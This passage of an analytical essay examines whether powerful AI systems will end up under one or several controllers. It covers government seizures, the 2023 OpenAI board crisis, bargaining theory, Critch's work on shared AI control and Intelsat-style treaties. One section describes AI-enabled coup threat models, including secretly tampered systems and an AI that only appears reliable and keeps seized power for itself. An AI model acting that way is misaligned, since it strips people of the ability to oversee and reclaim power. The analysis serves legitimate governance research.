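Real takeovers are often less complete. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies' managers kept running the mills under government orders until the Supreme Court ruled, less than two months later, that Truman had no authority to seize them. An AI laboratory would be harder to run without its staff than a steel mill, so a government that seized a laboratory would probably keep the researchers and would have to listen to them.

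A government could also take over gradually. It might begin with rules about who may buy the system, then approve senior staff, then decide which research comes first. Eventually the shareholders would still own the company but no longer make its decisions. For part of that time, the company and the government would both have a real say. This may be the most likely way for outside pressure to produce shared control, but the arrangement might not last, because the government could keep going until the company had no say left.

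A state may not act as one principal. In the Anthropic dispute, a defence secretary gave an order, one federal court struck down part of it, and another upheld the rest. Michael had described Mythos in May as "a separate national security moment" that officials were handling across the government. A seized system could have several principals if courts, legislators and rival departments each kept some power over it. But if the head of government could direct it alone, a takeover would move control from a company accountable to the state to a leader who may not be accountable to anyone.

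### How success divides a team

Critch and Krueger expect a system's creators to quarrel once it works. Until then, people can work together for years on a project they think will probably fail, since they have little reason to argue over rewards they don't expect to get.

Suppose a researcher disagrees with the majority about what the system should do. Let p be the chance that the project succeeds, q the chance that a quarrel changes the outcome, D how much better the researcher thinks their own plan would be, and K the cost of quarrelling, such as a lost job or a delayed project. A quarrel is worthwhile when

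pqD > K.

Suppose D = 1,000, q = 0.1 and K = 10. While the project has a 5 percent chance of success, the expected gain from speaking up is 5, which is less than K, so the researcher keeps quiet. Once the system works, p rises to 1 and the expected gain to 100, so speaking up makes sense even though the researcher's opinions haven't changed. D may also rise if the system turns out to be more powerful than expected.

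OpenAI came close to breaking apart in November 2023. On the 17th, four of its six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. A nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, so Microsoft, which had committed about 13 billion dollars, had no vote. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the removal, signed a letter threatening to leave. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who removed him had left the board.

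OpenAI's directors had the legal right to decide, but the staff could leave, and a laboratory without staff was worth very little. For a few days nobody could say with confidence who the company's principal was. Then one side won and the company went back to acting as one, so the dispute didn't produce two principals who directed its models together. The directors' stated complaint concerned candour, which suggests the quarrel wasn't simply about how to use a newly powerful system.

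People who lose an argument, or expect to, can also leave and start another company. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had worked at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Mira Murati, whom the directors named interim chief executive when they removed Altman, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Founders like these can build another system if they have enough knowledge, reputation and access to investors.

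Critch and Krueger expect disagreement among the creators to put several people in charge of one system, but at OpenAI it more often led to new companies, each with its own holder. Departures can therefore spread control even if nobody inside the original company agrees to share it. This works only while a new company can catch up and the people who leave know something their former employer can't easily replace.

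### If the AI does the work

The main objection to both routes is that this condition may fail. A person who wants to seize or keep power normally needs many others to cooperate. In August 1991, senior hardline Soviet officials sent troops and tanks into Moscow to take over the government. An elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, the plotters couldn't do it themselves, and the coup collapsed within three days.

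Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for the leader of a company or state to have other people's cooperation. If AI systems can fight, administer and do research, then soldiers, officials and researchers can no longer stop a leader by refusing to help. The report describes three ways AI could help such a leader seize power. The systems could be openly loyal to the leader, like an army that obeys one general and ignores the law. They could seem ordinary while secretly serving whoever had tampered with them. Or one small group could have sole access to certain abilities, such as much better military planning or cyberattacks.

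Reliable direction makes all this easier, which is a problem for the multiplicity thesis. An AI system that often misunderstands orders can't replace an army, and its holder will need people to check its work, but a system that reliably does what one principal wants can replace both the soldiers and the checkers. The thesis predicts that others will demand a say once such a system exists, but the system weakens their ability to get one. In the researcher example, if AI does the researcher's job and q falls from 0.1 to 0.005, the expected gain from a quarrel falls from 100 back to 5, so the researcher has no reason to speak up despite caring as much as before.

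The objection is strong when applied to November 2023. OpenAI's staff got their way because the company could not do without them. A board with enough AI systems that could do research could have let 700 people go and carried on. AI had not replaced the staff of any leading laboratory by late 2026, but Boise State Public Radio describes concern about a report that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up model development.

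Insiders might have little warning before they lose their leverage. Suppose a laboratory needs ten steps to make a new model, and AI can do nine of them. If the tenth is essential, the people who do it can still stop everything by walking out. When AI can do that step too, most of their leverage disappears at once. Staff who had won every dispute until then could easily think they were still safe.

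Critch replies that people fear concentrated power and resist it. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, he both predicts and encourages efforts to prevent its extreme forms. The events of 2026 partly support him. Public alarm led companies to let evaluators in, and a state government took OpenAI to court. But the people who resisted got mainly promises, reports and lawsuits, which all depend on whoever holds power continuing to respect courts and public opinion.

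Outsiders have some leverage that doesn't depend on their labour. A company that dismissed its whole staff would still need replacement chips and electricity from the local grid to run its data centres, and police could still enter the buildings. This leverage protects the public better against an overambitious chief executive than against a head of state, who may already command the police.

A leader who replaces people with AI must trust the AI to seize or keep power and then hand it back, with few humans left who could check or stop it. A system that only appears reliable might keep the power for itself. A cautious leader would therefore retain some human staff, who would have leverage. But the leaders most likely to attempt a coup may not be the most cautious.

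*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends putting rules against AI systems assisting coups in the documents that set out how a model should behave and in contracts with governments. A system trained to follow such rules could refuse an unlawful order, as the soldiers in Moscow did. But the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's contract terms and to Claude's refusals, and the appeals court accepted that a model which might refuse during an operation could endanger lives. That concern is reasonable, because a model can refuse a lawful order by mistake. Terms allowing "all lawful uses" would in principle still let a model refuse an unlawful order, but the model would have to recognise that the order was unlawful, and the officials giving it would have every reason to say it was lawful.

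## When rivals would rather share one system than build their own

A rival with its own laboratory can build a competing system instead of asking the first holder for a say in the existing one. The first holder may offer it a share of control to end the race. Most of the outsiders who got only inspection or a veto in 2026 couldn't build a competing system.

### What each side would accept

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained that rivals should usually prefer a deal to a fight, since both know that war is destructive. He asked why they don't settle beforehand and avoid the damage.

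Let A and B compete for a prize worth 1. A wins with probability p, the winner takes everything, and competing costs A an amount a and B an amount b. On average A gets p − a from the contest and B gets 1 − p − b. Both sides therefore prefer a deal that gives A a share x if

p − a < x < p + b.

Suppose companies A and B are racing to build the most powerful AI system, and the winner will control it. A has a 70 percent chance of winning. If control is worth 1, racing reduces A's expected payoff by 0.1 and B's by 0.15, partly through spending and partly through skipped safety work. A therefore expects 0.6 from the race and will accept any larger share. B expects 0.15, so it will accept any deal that leaves A with less than 0.85. If they agree that A gets 0.75, A gains 0.15 over what it expected from the race and B gains 0.10.

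The range of deals both sides would accept is as wide as their two costs of conflict added together. The model fits AI less well than war because an AI company can sell products while it races, which may offset its costs. If racing brings B a net gain of 0.12, B will demand at least 0.42 of the prize. A still demands 0.6, so the two demands total more than the whole prize and no division satisfies both. Companies want to stop racing only if it hurts them, and one with fast-growing sales may lose little by racing even if the public bears a great deal of risk.

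Fearon also assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. People who dislike it will accept more deals. Suppose each side's utility is the square root of its share. A then values a 70 percent chance of getting everything the same as a guaranteed 49 percent share, and B values its 30 percent chance the same as a guaranteed 9 percent. Both sides would therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 49 and 91 percent over racing, even if racing is free. Fearon doubts that many heads of state have had a compulsive gambler's taste for risk. The assumption is less safe for founders of AI companies, since they have already chosen a very risky line of work.

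### How the bargain breaks

The two sides may disagree about who would win. If B privately thinks its own chance is 60 percent, it will demand at least 0.45, which is too much for A. With these costs, no deal is possible once B puts its chance above 55 percent.

If B told A what it knows, A would have little reason to believe it. A laboratory has reason to say it has found a much better training method whether or not it has, because the claim could win it better terms. A laboratory telling the truth might have to reveal the method to prove its claim, which would help its rival if the talks failed. Fearon therefore attributes failed bargaining to private information combined with a reason to lie about it, since rivals who only lacked information could fix that by talking.

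A joint project would ease this problem once it was running, because engineers from both sides would see the same results. It would help less with reaching an agreement, since the parties need some idea of what each would contribute before they divide the shares. An evaluator both sides trust could check their claims without revealing their methods to each other.

A bargain can also fail because one side will soon be strong enough to break it. Suppose that whoever wins the race keeps control for good, and that a tenth of the prize's value comes this year and the rest later. A's chance of winning is 70 percent now but will be 95 percent next year. A offers B a fifth of the whole prize, and both would do better under that deal than by racing. Next year, however, B's chance of winning will be too small to justify the cost of a race, so A could take the offer back. The most A can hand over before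 then is the tenth that comes this year. B races now because it can expect 15 percent of the prize from racing, after the cost of the race.

Rivals can fail to reach a deal they would both prefer because at least one of them would later have reason to break it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause many such failures. AI developers' relative positions can change within months, which makes it harder for them to agree to share one system.

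If A and B give up their separate programmes and build only a joint system, A no longer pulls ahead of B, which could remove the cause of their commitment problem. But whoever houses the computers or employs the engineers might still seize the system, and the temptation grows as the system improves. Unless the parties can make seizure difficult, they will have replaced one commitment problem with another.

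Finally, the prize may be impossible to divide. Fearon's example is the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. He thinks such cases are rarer than they look, because rivals can pay each other, trade one issue for another, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid internal wars.

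Powell goes further and argues that rivals can reach a deal even when they cannot split the prize. In the example above, a lottery that gives A the whole system with probability 0.7 is worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, which is more than either expects from racing. The main difficulty is getting the loser to accept the lottery's result.

Two owners of an AI system can divide its computing time or profits as finely as they like. But whether to switch it off is a single decision, so they need a rule for what the system should do when they disagree.

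### One system with two principals

Critch was working on such a rule in 2017, three years before he and Krueger published the multiplicity thesis. His paper *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* imagines two nations deciding whether to deploy an extremely powerful system together, and a couple whose household robot gets conflicting orders. He wanted to make the negotiation easy enough that the parties wouldn't give up and get separate systems.

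A party's utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much that party likes it. A policy is a complete plan for what the system will do in every situation. A policy is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, if no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off.

If the two principals have the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, an efficient policy is one that maximises the expected value of

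w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the principals' utility functions and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights that add up to 1. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, attribute this result to the economist John Harsanyi. It reduces a negotiation over thousands of possible situations to a negotiation over one number, since the second weight follows from the first.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each party should get. As Critch points out, a system that serves A and ignores B is efficient, because nobody could help B without taking something from A. But B would never agree to it. The parties still have to find weights within Fearon's range, where each of them is better off than it would be alone.

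Suppose the system divides a fixed stock of resources, and each principal values a share s at its natural logarithm, ln s. Doubling a principal's share then adds the same amount of utility whether the share was large or small. The whole stock has a utility of 0, and any smaller share has a negative one. With these utilities, each principal's share equals its weight. If two principals have equal weights, each gets half the stock, for a utility of ln 0.5, or about −0.69.

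The weights divide the shares this neatly only if each additional unit is worth less to a principal than the one before. If both principals valued shares in proportion to their size, a system with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give A everything, because each unit would add more to the weighted total in A's hands than in B's. The parties would then have to specify each side's share in the agreement.

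### When the principals disagree about the facts

Two governments that distrust each other will rarely have the same beliefs about the future. Critch proved that fixed weights are then inefficient. An efficient policy uses each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal. It also multiplies each starting weight by the probability which that principal gave to what the system has since observed:

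new weight ∝ starting weight × probability the principal gave to the observations.

Suppose A thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a new chip design will work, and B thinks there is a 10 percent chance. They start with equal weights. If the design works, A's weight becomes 0.9 and B's 0.1. If it fails, the weights are reversed. A therefore expects

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.33,

and so does B. Each would have expected −0.69 from a fixed half share. In A's eyes the new arrangement is as good as a guaranteed 72 percent of the stock, and in B's eyes it is too.

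The two principals have in effect made a bet, and the winner gains influence over the system. In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who disagree about whether it will look red or green to the robot. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour, each expects 27. A robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake can't give both of them an expected value that high. With roughly equal weights it always cuts the cake in half, and with very unequal weights it always gives the whole cake to the same person.

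The policy is efficient by the principals' own beliefs, and both welcome the bet, but they can't both be right about the odds, and both may be wrong. If the chip design has an even chance of working, each can expect a utility of about −1.20, much worse than a fixed half share. A gains from the arrangement only if the true probability is above about 73 percent, and B only if it is below about 27 percent. Between those values, both do worse on average than they would with a fixed half share.

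A second difficulty is that shared control may not last, because the weights keep changing as the system observes more. Suppose A gave a probability of 0.6 to each of ten events that occurred, while B gave each of them 0.5. A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.86. After twenty such events it is above 0.97. One of two principals who began as equals can therefore end up with almost all the influence because it was a slightly better forecaster.

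B agreed to this because it expected to be the better forecaster. By the twentieth event, it has good reason to regret the agreement and to break it if it can. The efficient policy therefore depends on the kind of commitment that Fearon and Powell argue is hard to secure. Cautious parties might set a minimum for each weight, accepting a less efficient policy that both will still honour in ten years.

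### What the parties have to know

Critch assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and the policy they have chosen, that each knows the other knows, and that they still disagree after hearing each other out. Fearon cites another argument of Harsanyi's that makes this look rather odd, which is that fully rational people with the same information should reach the same probabilities. On that view, if B hears that A is 90 percent sure about the chip design, B should ask what A has seen. Critch accepts that the assumption is unrealistic when one side holds private information, and suggests that a principal might trade some control for access to what the other knows. Real governments seem able to hear each other's arguments for years without agreeing, so the theorem may fit them better than it fits perfect reasoners.

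The parties must also report their beliefs honestly, but the rule gives them a reason not to. Suppose A really believes the design has a 0.9 chance of working, and B honestly reports 0.1. By reporting 0.63 instead, A would lose only a little of its share if the design works, because B has put so little weight on that outcome, and would almost triple its share if the design fails.

| What they report | Shares if it works (A, B) | Shares if it fails (A, B) | Utility A expects | Utility B expects |
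|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth: 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.90 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only A shades: 0.63 and 0.1 | 0.86, 0.14 | 0.29, 0.71 | −0.26 | −0.51 |
| Both shade: 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

If both misreport to their own best advantage, they settle on reports of 0.75 and 0.25, where neither gains by changing its report alone. Each then expects −0.40, so lying removes only part of the gain from betting. This is a mild case, because B's utility function is known and only one event matters. A principal could also exaggerate how well it would do without the agreement and demand a larger starting weight. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems his result leaves unsolved.

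### Two obedient systems can still fail their principals

Parties who can't agree on a joint system might each build their own, but being able to direct each system reliably doesn't ensure that the systems will do well together. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies what happens when several principals each hand their decisions to a machine. It separates control, which is whether each machine acts as its principal wants, from cooperation, which is whether the machines do well together. Either can fail because preferences conflict or because a machine lacks ability.

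In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car gets 6 for the motorway or 2 for the beach road, but loses 3 if both take the motorway and 2 if both take the beach road. If each car pursues exactly its passenger's goals, the motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does, so both take it and get 3 each. If one had taken the beach road, the average would have been 4.

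Sourbut and colleagues prove that even with perfect control, there is no limit to how much the principals can lose in the only stable outcome of a game with two players and two choices. An AI race can have this structure. Suppose two developers would each get 99 if both held back and 1 if both raced, while a developer that raced alone would get 100 and leave the other with nothing. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 99, even though their systems follow instructions perfectly.

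A joint system could prevent the waste in both examples. It would send one car by each route, perhaps letting the passengers take turns on the motorway, and it wouldn't race against itself. But the principals' wishes may still conflict. The system can't give both passengers the 6 that each would most like, because only one of them can have the motorway to themselves.

Separate systems could also reach the better outcome in the car example. The car that took the motorway could pay 2 to the other, leaving each with 4. This works if the payment is certain to arrive, so the case for a joint system is strongest when separate systems can't make binding promises.

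### Joint or merely compatible

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Stefan Torges builds on Jesse Clifton's research on conflict between AI systems. He compares two ways developers could act now to keep their future systems from ruinous disputes. They could build one system together, or they could build separate systems and agree on features that make them compatible, such as similar training environments or limits on how the systems may behave.

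Torges doubts that developers can leave this to the machines. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe and still came close to it. More intelligent negotiators might do no better if they had different ideas of a fair deal. Torges compares this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from students at Western universities were usually between 42 and 48 percent, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. A system that had learned to offer 25 percent might face one that had learned to refuse anything below 40, and they would fail to reach a deal even though both were acting as they were trained to.

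The systems could try to agree on a common standard of fairness, but each standard favours one side, so they would have to bargain over the standard too. Torges thinks human developers have an advantage here because they know less. If neither developer can tell which standard will favour it in twenty years, both have more reason to accept any standard that prevents a conflict.

From the public's point of view, Torges prefers the joint system because it avoids a conflict between two separate ones. From the developers' point of view, he sees at least weak reasons to keep the systems separate. One could be that a company with its own system keeps its customers and trade secrets, and can leave if the other side cheats. A company that has merged its work with a rival's may have no system of its own to fall back on. Outsiders also have a reason to hesitate, because two companies that once competed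 for their business would become one powerful supplier.

Torges also shows how timing could prevent an agreement that both sides want. Suppose each developer gets 3 if both adopt the arrangement it prefers, 2 if both adopt the other's, and nothing if they fail to match. If one developer clearly moves first, the other does best to follow. If they choose at the same time and neither can predict the other, one stable pattern is for each to insist on its own arrangement 60 percent of the time. They then fail to match 52 percent of the time, and each averages 1.2, less than the 2 it would get if both adopted the other's arrangement.

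Close races resemble the second situation. Developers can agree most easily when one of them is far ahead, but by then the leader may have a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. It would then have little need to share. The best time for a deal may therefore be early, while the developers are still unsure who will lead and have time to negotiate.

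### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI made the best-known company commitment of this kind in its 2018 charter, promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

OpenAI's charter leaves the details of helping a rival project to case-by-case agreements. It contains no voting rule and doesn't say what share of the project OpenAI would get in return for its help. Unless OpenAI negotiated a say in the project's decisions, lending its engineers and computers to a rival would reduce the number of systems but still leave only one principal directing the winning one.

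OpenAI would also have to judge for itself whether the promise applies. A company that wants to keep competing can decide that its rival isn't careful enough, or that success is still three years away. Such a judgement is easiest to distort when two companies are about equally advanced, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in November 2026.

### How the United States shared its satellites

Governments have shared control of an important technology before. In 1964, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, under interim agreements. Intelsat built and ran the global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how it worked. Members invested money and received satellite service, returns on their investment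 and access to the technical information.

Votes depended on use of the system. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5. But on fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed members with another 12.5 percent to agree, which meant at least some of the Europeans. For certain decisions about satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could only delay such a decision. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

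The United States could have built the system alone. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival, realised that they didn't have the technology and took the best terms they could get. In the terms of Fearon's model, the United States was A, and its chance of winning was close to 1. It shared anyway because sharing made the prize larger. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, which it could hardly win by imposing a system on them, and it needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them on their territory.

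The members also adapted the arrangement to changes in power. The 1964 agreements were quick to negotiate and favoured the United States, which promised in return to renegotiate later. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent, transferred management away from an American company and made it easier for members to set up separate regional systems. The United States kept its promise even though it expected worse terms. It could accept them because no country was going to dominate the world with communications satellites.

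Intelsat held a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade. Domestic systems began to compete with it in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and it was a private company by 2001. Sharing Intelsat delayed independent systems but did not prevent them.

### A treaty for one AI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts these rules to AI. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would contract the work out to one or more AI companies and ban frontier training outside the project.

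The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity. The other founders would share 15 percent, and countries that stopped their own frontier training would share 10 percent. The project would sell the remaining 23 percent to other countries, companies and individuals, though only countries could vote. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These include what goals to train into the system and whether to deploy it or release its weights.

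The second condition protects the smaller founders best. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would own about 68 percent of the voting equity. It could then reach two-thirds by itself, unless the treaty fixed its voting share at 52 percent. But with nine founders, the second condition would still require the United States to get five others to agree, and any four founders could block a major decision. Control would be shared in a limited way, with one principal directing the system from day to day and the others able to jointly block the largest changes.

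Forethought's plan includes safeguards against seizure. Half the computing would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders. These measures address the commitment problem much more directly than voting rules do, because a government that has seized a data centre can ignore the others' votes. They may not be enough, because the project has to decrypt the weights somewhere to run the model, and whoever controls that site has a chance to copy them.

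A reader made a related objection in the forum discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, arguing that it might be impossible to stop the technology from spreading out of a multilateral project. More members mean more people with access, and if one of them took the weights home, the project would have created a second independent holder of the system it was meant to share. Splitting the weights between members would partly address this, but the engineers would still know much of how to build such a system.

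The United States would need a reason to accept even these limits. Forethought suggests that the country could share the cost, recruit foreign talent and secure its supply of chips. The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or to build a competing system. In Fearon's terms, these threats raise the United States' cost of going alone. If that cost rises from 0.1 to 0.2 in the example with p = 0.7, the smallest share A will accept falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Forethought admits that many of the demands seem very unlikely today, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was close.

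As of December 2026, no government or company appears to have set up a binding joint project to build AGI. When Forethought proposed its treaty in January, none of the governments it names had sponsored it. The treaty would be easier to achieve if American leaders expected AI to start improving itself extremely fast, because they would then give up more for a secure lead. But Forethought thinks they are more likely to see AI as a very important technology on the scale of electricity or flight. In that case, sharing the cost would be one of the better arguments for joining, but it may not persuade a country whose companies can raise the money themselves.

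## Whether developers sell access or keep the system to themselves

A company that can pay for a powerful system without partners still has to decide how to make money from it. Critch and Krueger expect the creators to duplicate the system and sell it, and the usual economics of software support that prediction. The developer pays the large cost of training once. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, so each further instance costs little more than the hardware and electricity that run it.

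Suppose a system costs 2 billion dollars to train, and the developer charges each customer 150 dollars for a year's use, which costs 50 dollars to provide. With 10 million customers, the developer recovers only half of the training cost that year. It breaks even at 20 million customers, and at 100 million it makes a profit of 8 billion dollars.

Buyers also have things the developer lacks. A hospital has patient records and scanners, and a carmaker has factories and dealers. A model that can design a better gearbox is worth more to the carmaker than to a software company that would first have to build a foundry, so both companies gain if the carmaker pays to use it.

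### When private use pays better

Developers have less reason to sell access as the system does more of the work unaided. A developer whose system can run a whole business has less need of a buyer's staff, and may earn more by competing with firms it could beat than by renting the system to them. Some investment firms already behave this way, since a trading method earns less once competitors use it. Renaissance Technologies keeps its computer trading methods secret and runs its most profitable fund, Medallion, almost entirely for its own staff.

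Selling is the better choice when

R > U + A.

R is licence revenue minus the cost of serving customers. U is what the developer could earn by using the same computing capacity itself. A is the value of the advantage it keeps over rivals by denying them the system.

Suppose a developer has enough chips to run its system on a million engineering projects a year. If it sold access, it would collect 400 dollars a project after running costs from customers, who have their own data and equipment, so R is 400 million dollars. Working alone, it would make 200 dollars a project, so U is 200 million. Keeping the system from rivals is worth another 100 million, which brings the value of not selling to 300 million. The developer would therefore be 100 million dollars better off selling.

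The next version needs much less help. Customers will now pay 600 dollars a project, but the developer can make 700 by doing the project itself, and the advantage over rivals from keeping the system has grown to 200 million dollars. Keeping the system is worth 900 million in total, compared with 600 million from selling it, so the developer keeps it even though customers value it more than the old version.

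U matters this much only because chips are scarce. A developer with chips to spare could both sell the system and use it, and its only loss would come from customers competing with it. Chips were scarce in 2026. In July, Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, noted that Anthropic had shaped its original plan for subscribers' access to Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, around concerns about computing capacity. He wondered whether the company would have to cut back on training to serve the model.

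The buyers' data and factories may also protect them less than they hope, because a rich enough developer can buy a carmaker. It can't buy every carmaker, hospital and bank at once, and competition authorities might stop it before then. The developer would probably enter the few trades where its system needs the least help and sell access to everyone else.

Competition makes selling access more attractive. If a rival starts renting out an equally good system, the developer can no longer deny others that capability by withholding its own, so A falls to zero. The rival's customers will also undercut the developer's own projects. If that reduces U from 700 to 400 million while the price of a licence falls only to 500 dollars a project, selling is again the better choice. The temptation to keep a system is therefore strongest for the first developer to have one, while nobody else has its equal.

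### The record of selling

Developers have mostly sold access so far. OpenAI's chief financial officer said the company's annualised revenue passed 20 billion dollars in 2025. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annualised revenue near 70 billion dollars in September 2026. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above 65 billion dollars at the end of July.

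User numbers are an even rougher measure. Most of the 1.2 billion ChatGPT users mentioned earlier pay nothing. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, but Anthropic had released the model only three days earlier, so it was probably counting everyone who could have used the model.

Developers also need the money from selling access. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has committed to spending 100 billion dollars on Amazon's cloud services over the next decade. Amazon has pledged to invest up to 20 billion dollars more in Anthropic if Anthropic meets commercial milestones. If a developer with obligations like these stopped selling access, it would have to replace its licence revenue very quickly.

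Some developers go further and publish weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI did so with two smaller models that August. Giving a model away can make sense for a company that makes its money in other ways. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that publishing weights didn't undercut Meta's revenue because Meta's business wasn't selling access to models. A company that sells chips or cloud computing may even gain, since everyone who downloads a model needs hardware to run it.

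Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but keeps those of its more powerful Gemini models to itself and sells access to them. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* warns that smaller open-weight models might struggle to repair complex security flaws and leave customers to build their own tools. The warning promotes Gemini, but it also reflects a common strategy in which a company gives away the model it is willing to lose control of and sells access to the better one.

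### What developers held back in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each limited who could use their strongest models, and each gave the risk of cyberattacks as the reason.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A general release would need strong safeguards against misuse. *Expanding Project Glasswing* says no developer had yet built them, as far as Anthropic knew.

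ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026) reports that on 2 June Anthropic gave access to Mythos to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including operators of power grids, water systems and hospitals.

A week later Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards that block or redirect sensitive requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It released Claude Mythos 5, which doesn't have those restrictions, only to vetted government cyber defenders and research partners, according to the Estonian site am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*.

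In October Anthropic opened the successor, Mythos 5.1, to more security teams through a verification programme with three tiers. Security teams at businesses, universities and charities can apply for the lowest tier, as can individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the top tier is for organisations authorised to test infrastructure such as power grids and interbank transfer systems, and Anthropic reviews those applicants together with the US government. By 30 November verified American public sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

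A test that Help Net Security describes suggests how much these tiers matter. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges that each required planning and carrying out a multistage cyber operation, with five attempts at each. With an ordinary customer's access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With access at the lowest tier, they blocked 46 and the other four succeeded. At the middle tier they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Customers at all three levels of access would be using the same model, but only those at the middle tier could do much of this work with it.

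OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra in much the same way. It delayed the model in August after tests showed critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On 3 September it gave access first to some organisations in Daybreak, its programme for vetted cyber defenders, and then to paying customers on all but the cheapest plan (Gulf News, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*). The version on general sale refuses advanced tasks such as writing a working exploit for a software flaw.

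OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says the company wanted to equip defenders before attackers could use AI at scale. In November it gave more organisations, as well as individual researchers, early access to Astra for defensive work. It also released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research, to a few approved customers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (Riley, 2026) reports that all customers in Daybreak's more permissive tier were to get the model within weeks.

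Google had the shortest delay. When it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, only testers, governments and trusted partners could use it. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says the aim was to give defenders, such as hospitals and telecommunications companies, a head start. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* adds that partners may not resell or share their access. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that Google opened Argon to developers and paying subscribers two weeks after the announcement, while free users still had to wait.

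Anthropic let Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI, use Mythos Preview while the public could not, and it offered participants up to 100 million dollars of free use. A company trying to maximise A would have shut its rivals out first. The restrictions fit the earlier calculation about misuse better than they fit a developer keeping a system for its own profit. In that calculation, a developer withholds a perfectly obedient system because a few users could do enormous damage with it.

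There is some reason for suspicion, as ETV Bharat reports that critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to attract attention, and that the company filed for its stock market listing the day before it expanded the programme. However, it also reports that companies which tested Mythos have since backed up the claims about its abilities. Limiting access may also have helped commercially, because a developer short of chips has to ration its best model somehow. Once the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost 125 dollars per million output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces), while Argon started at 10 dollars.

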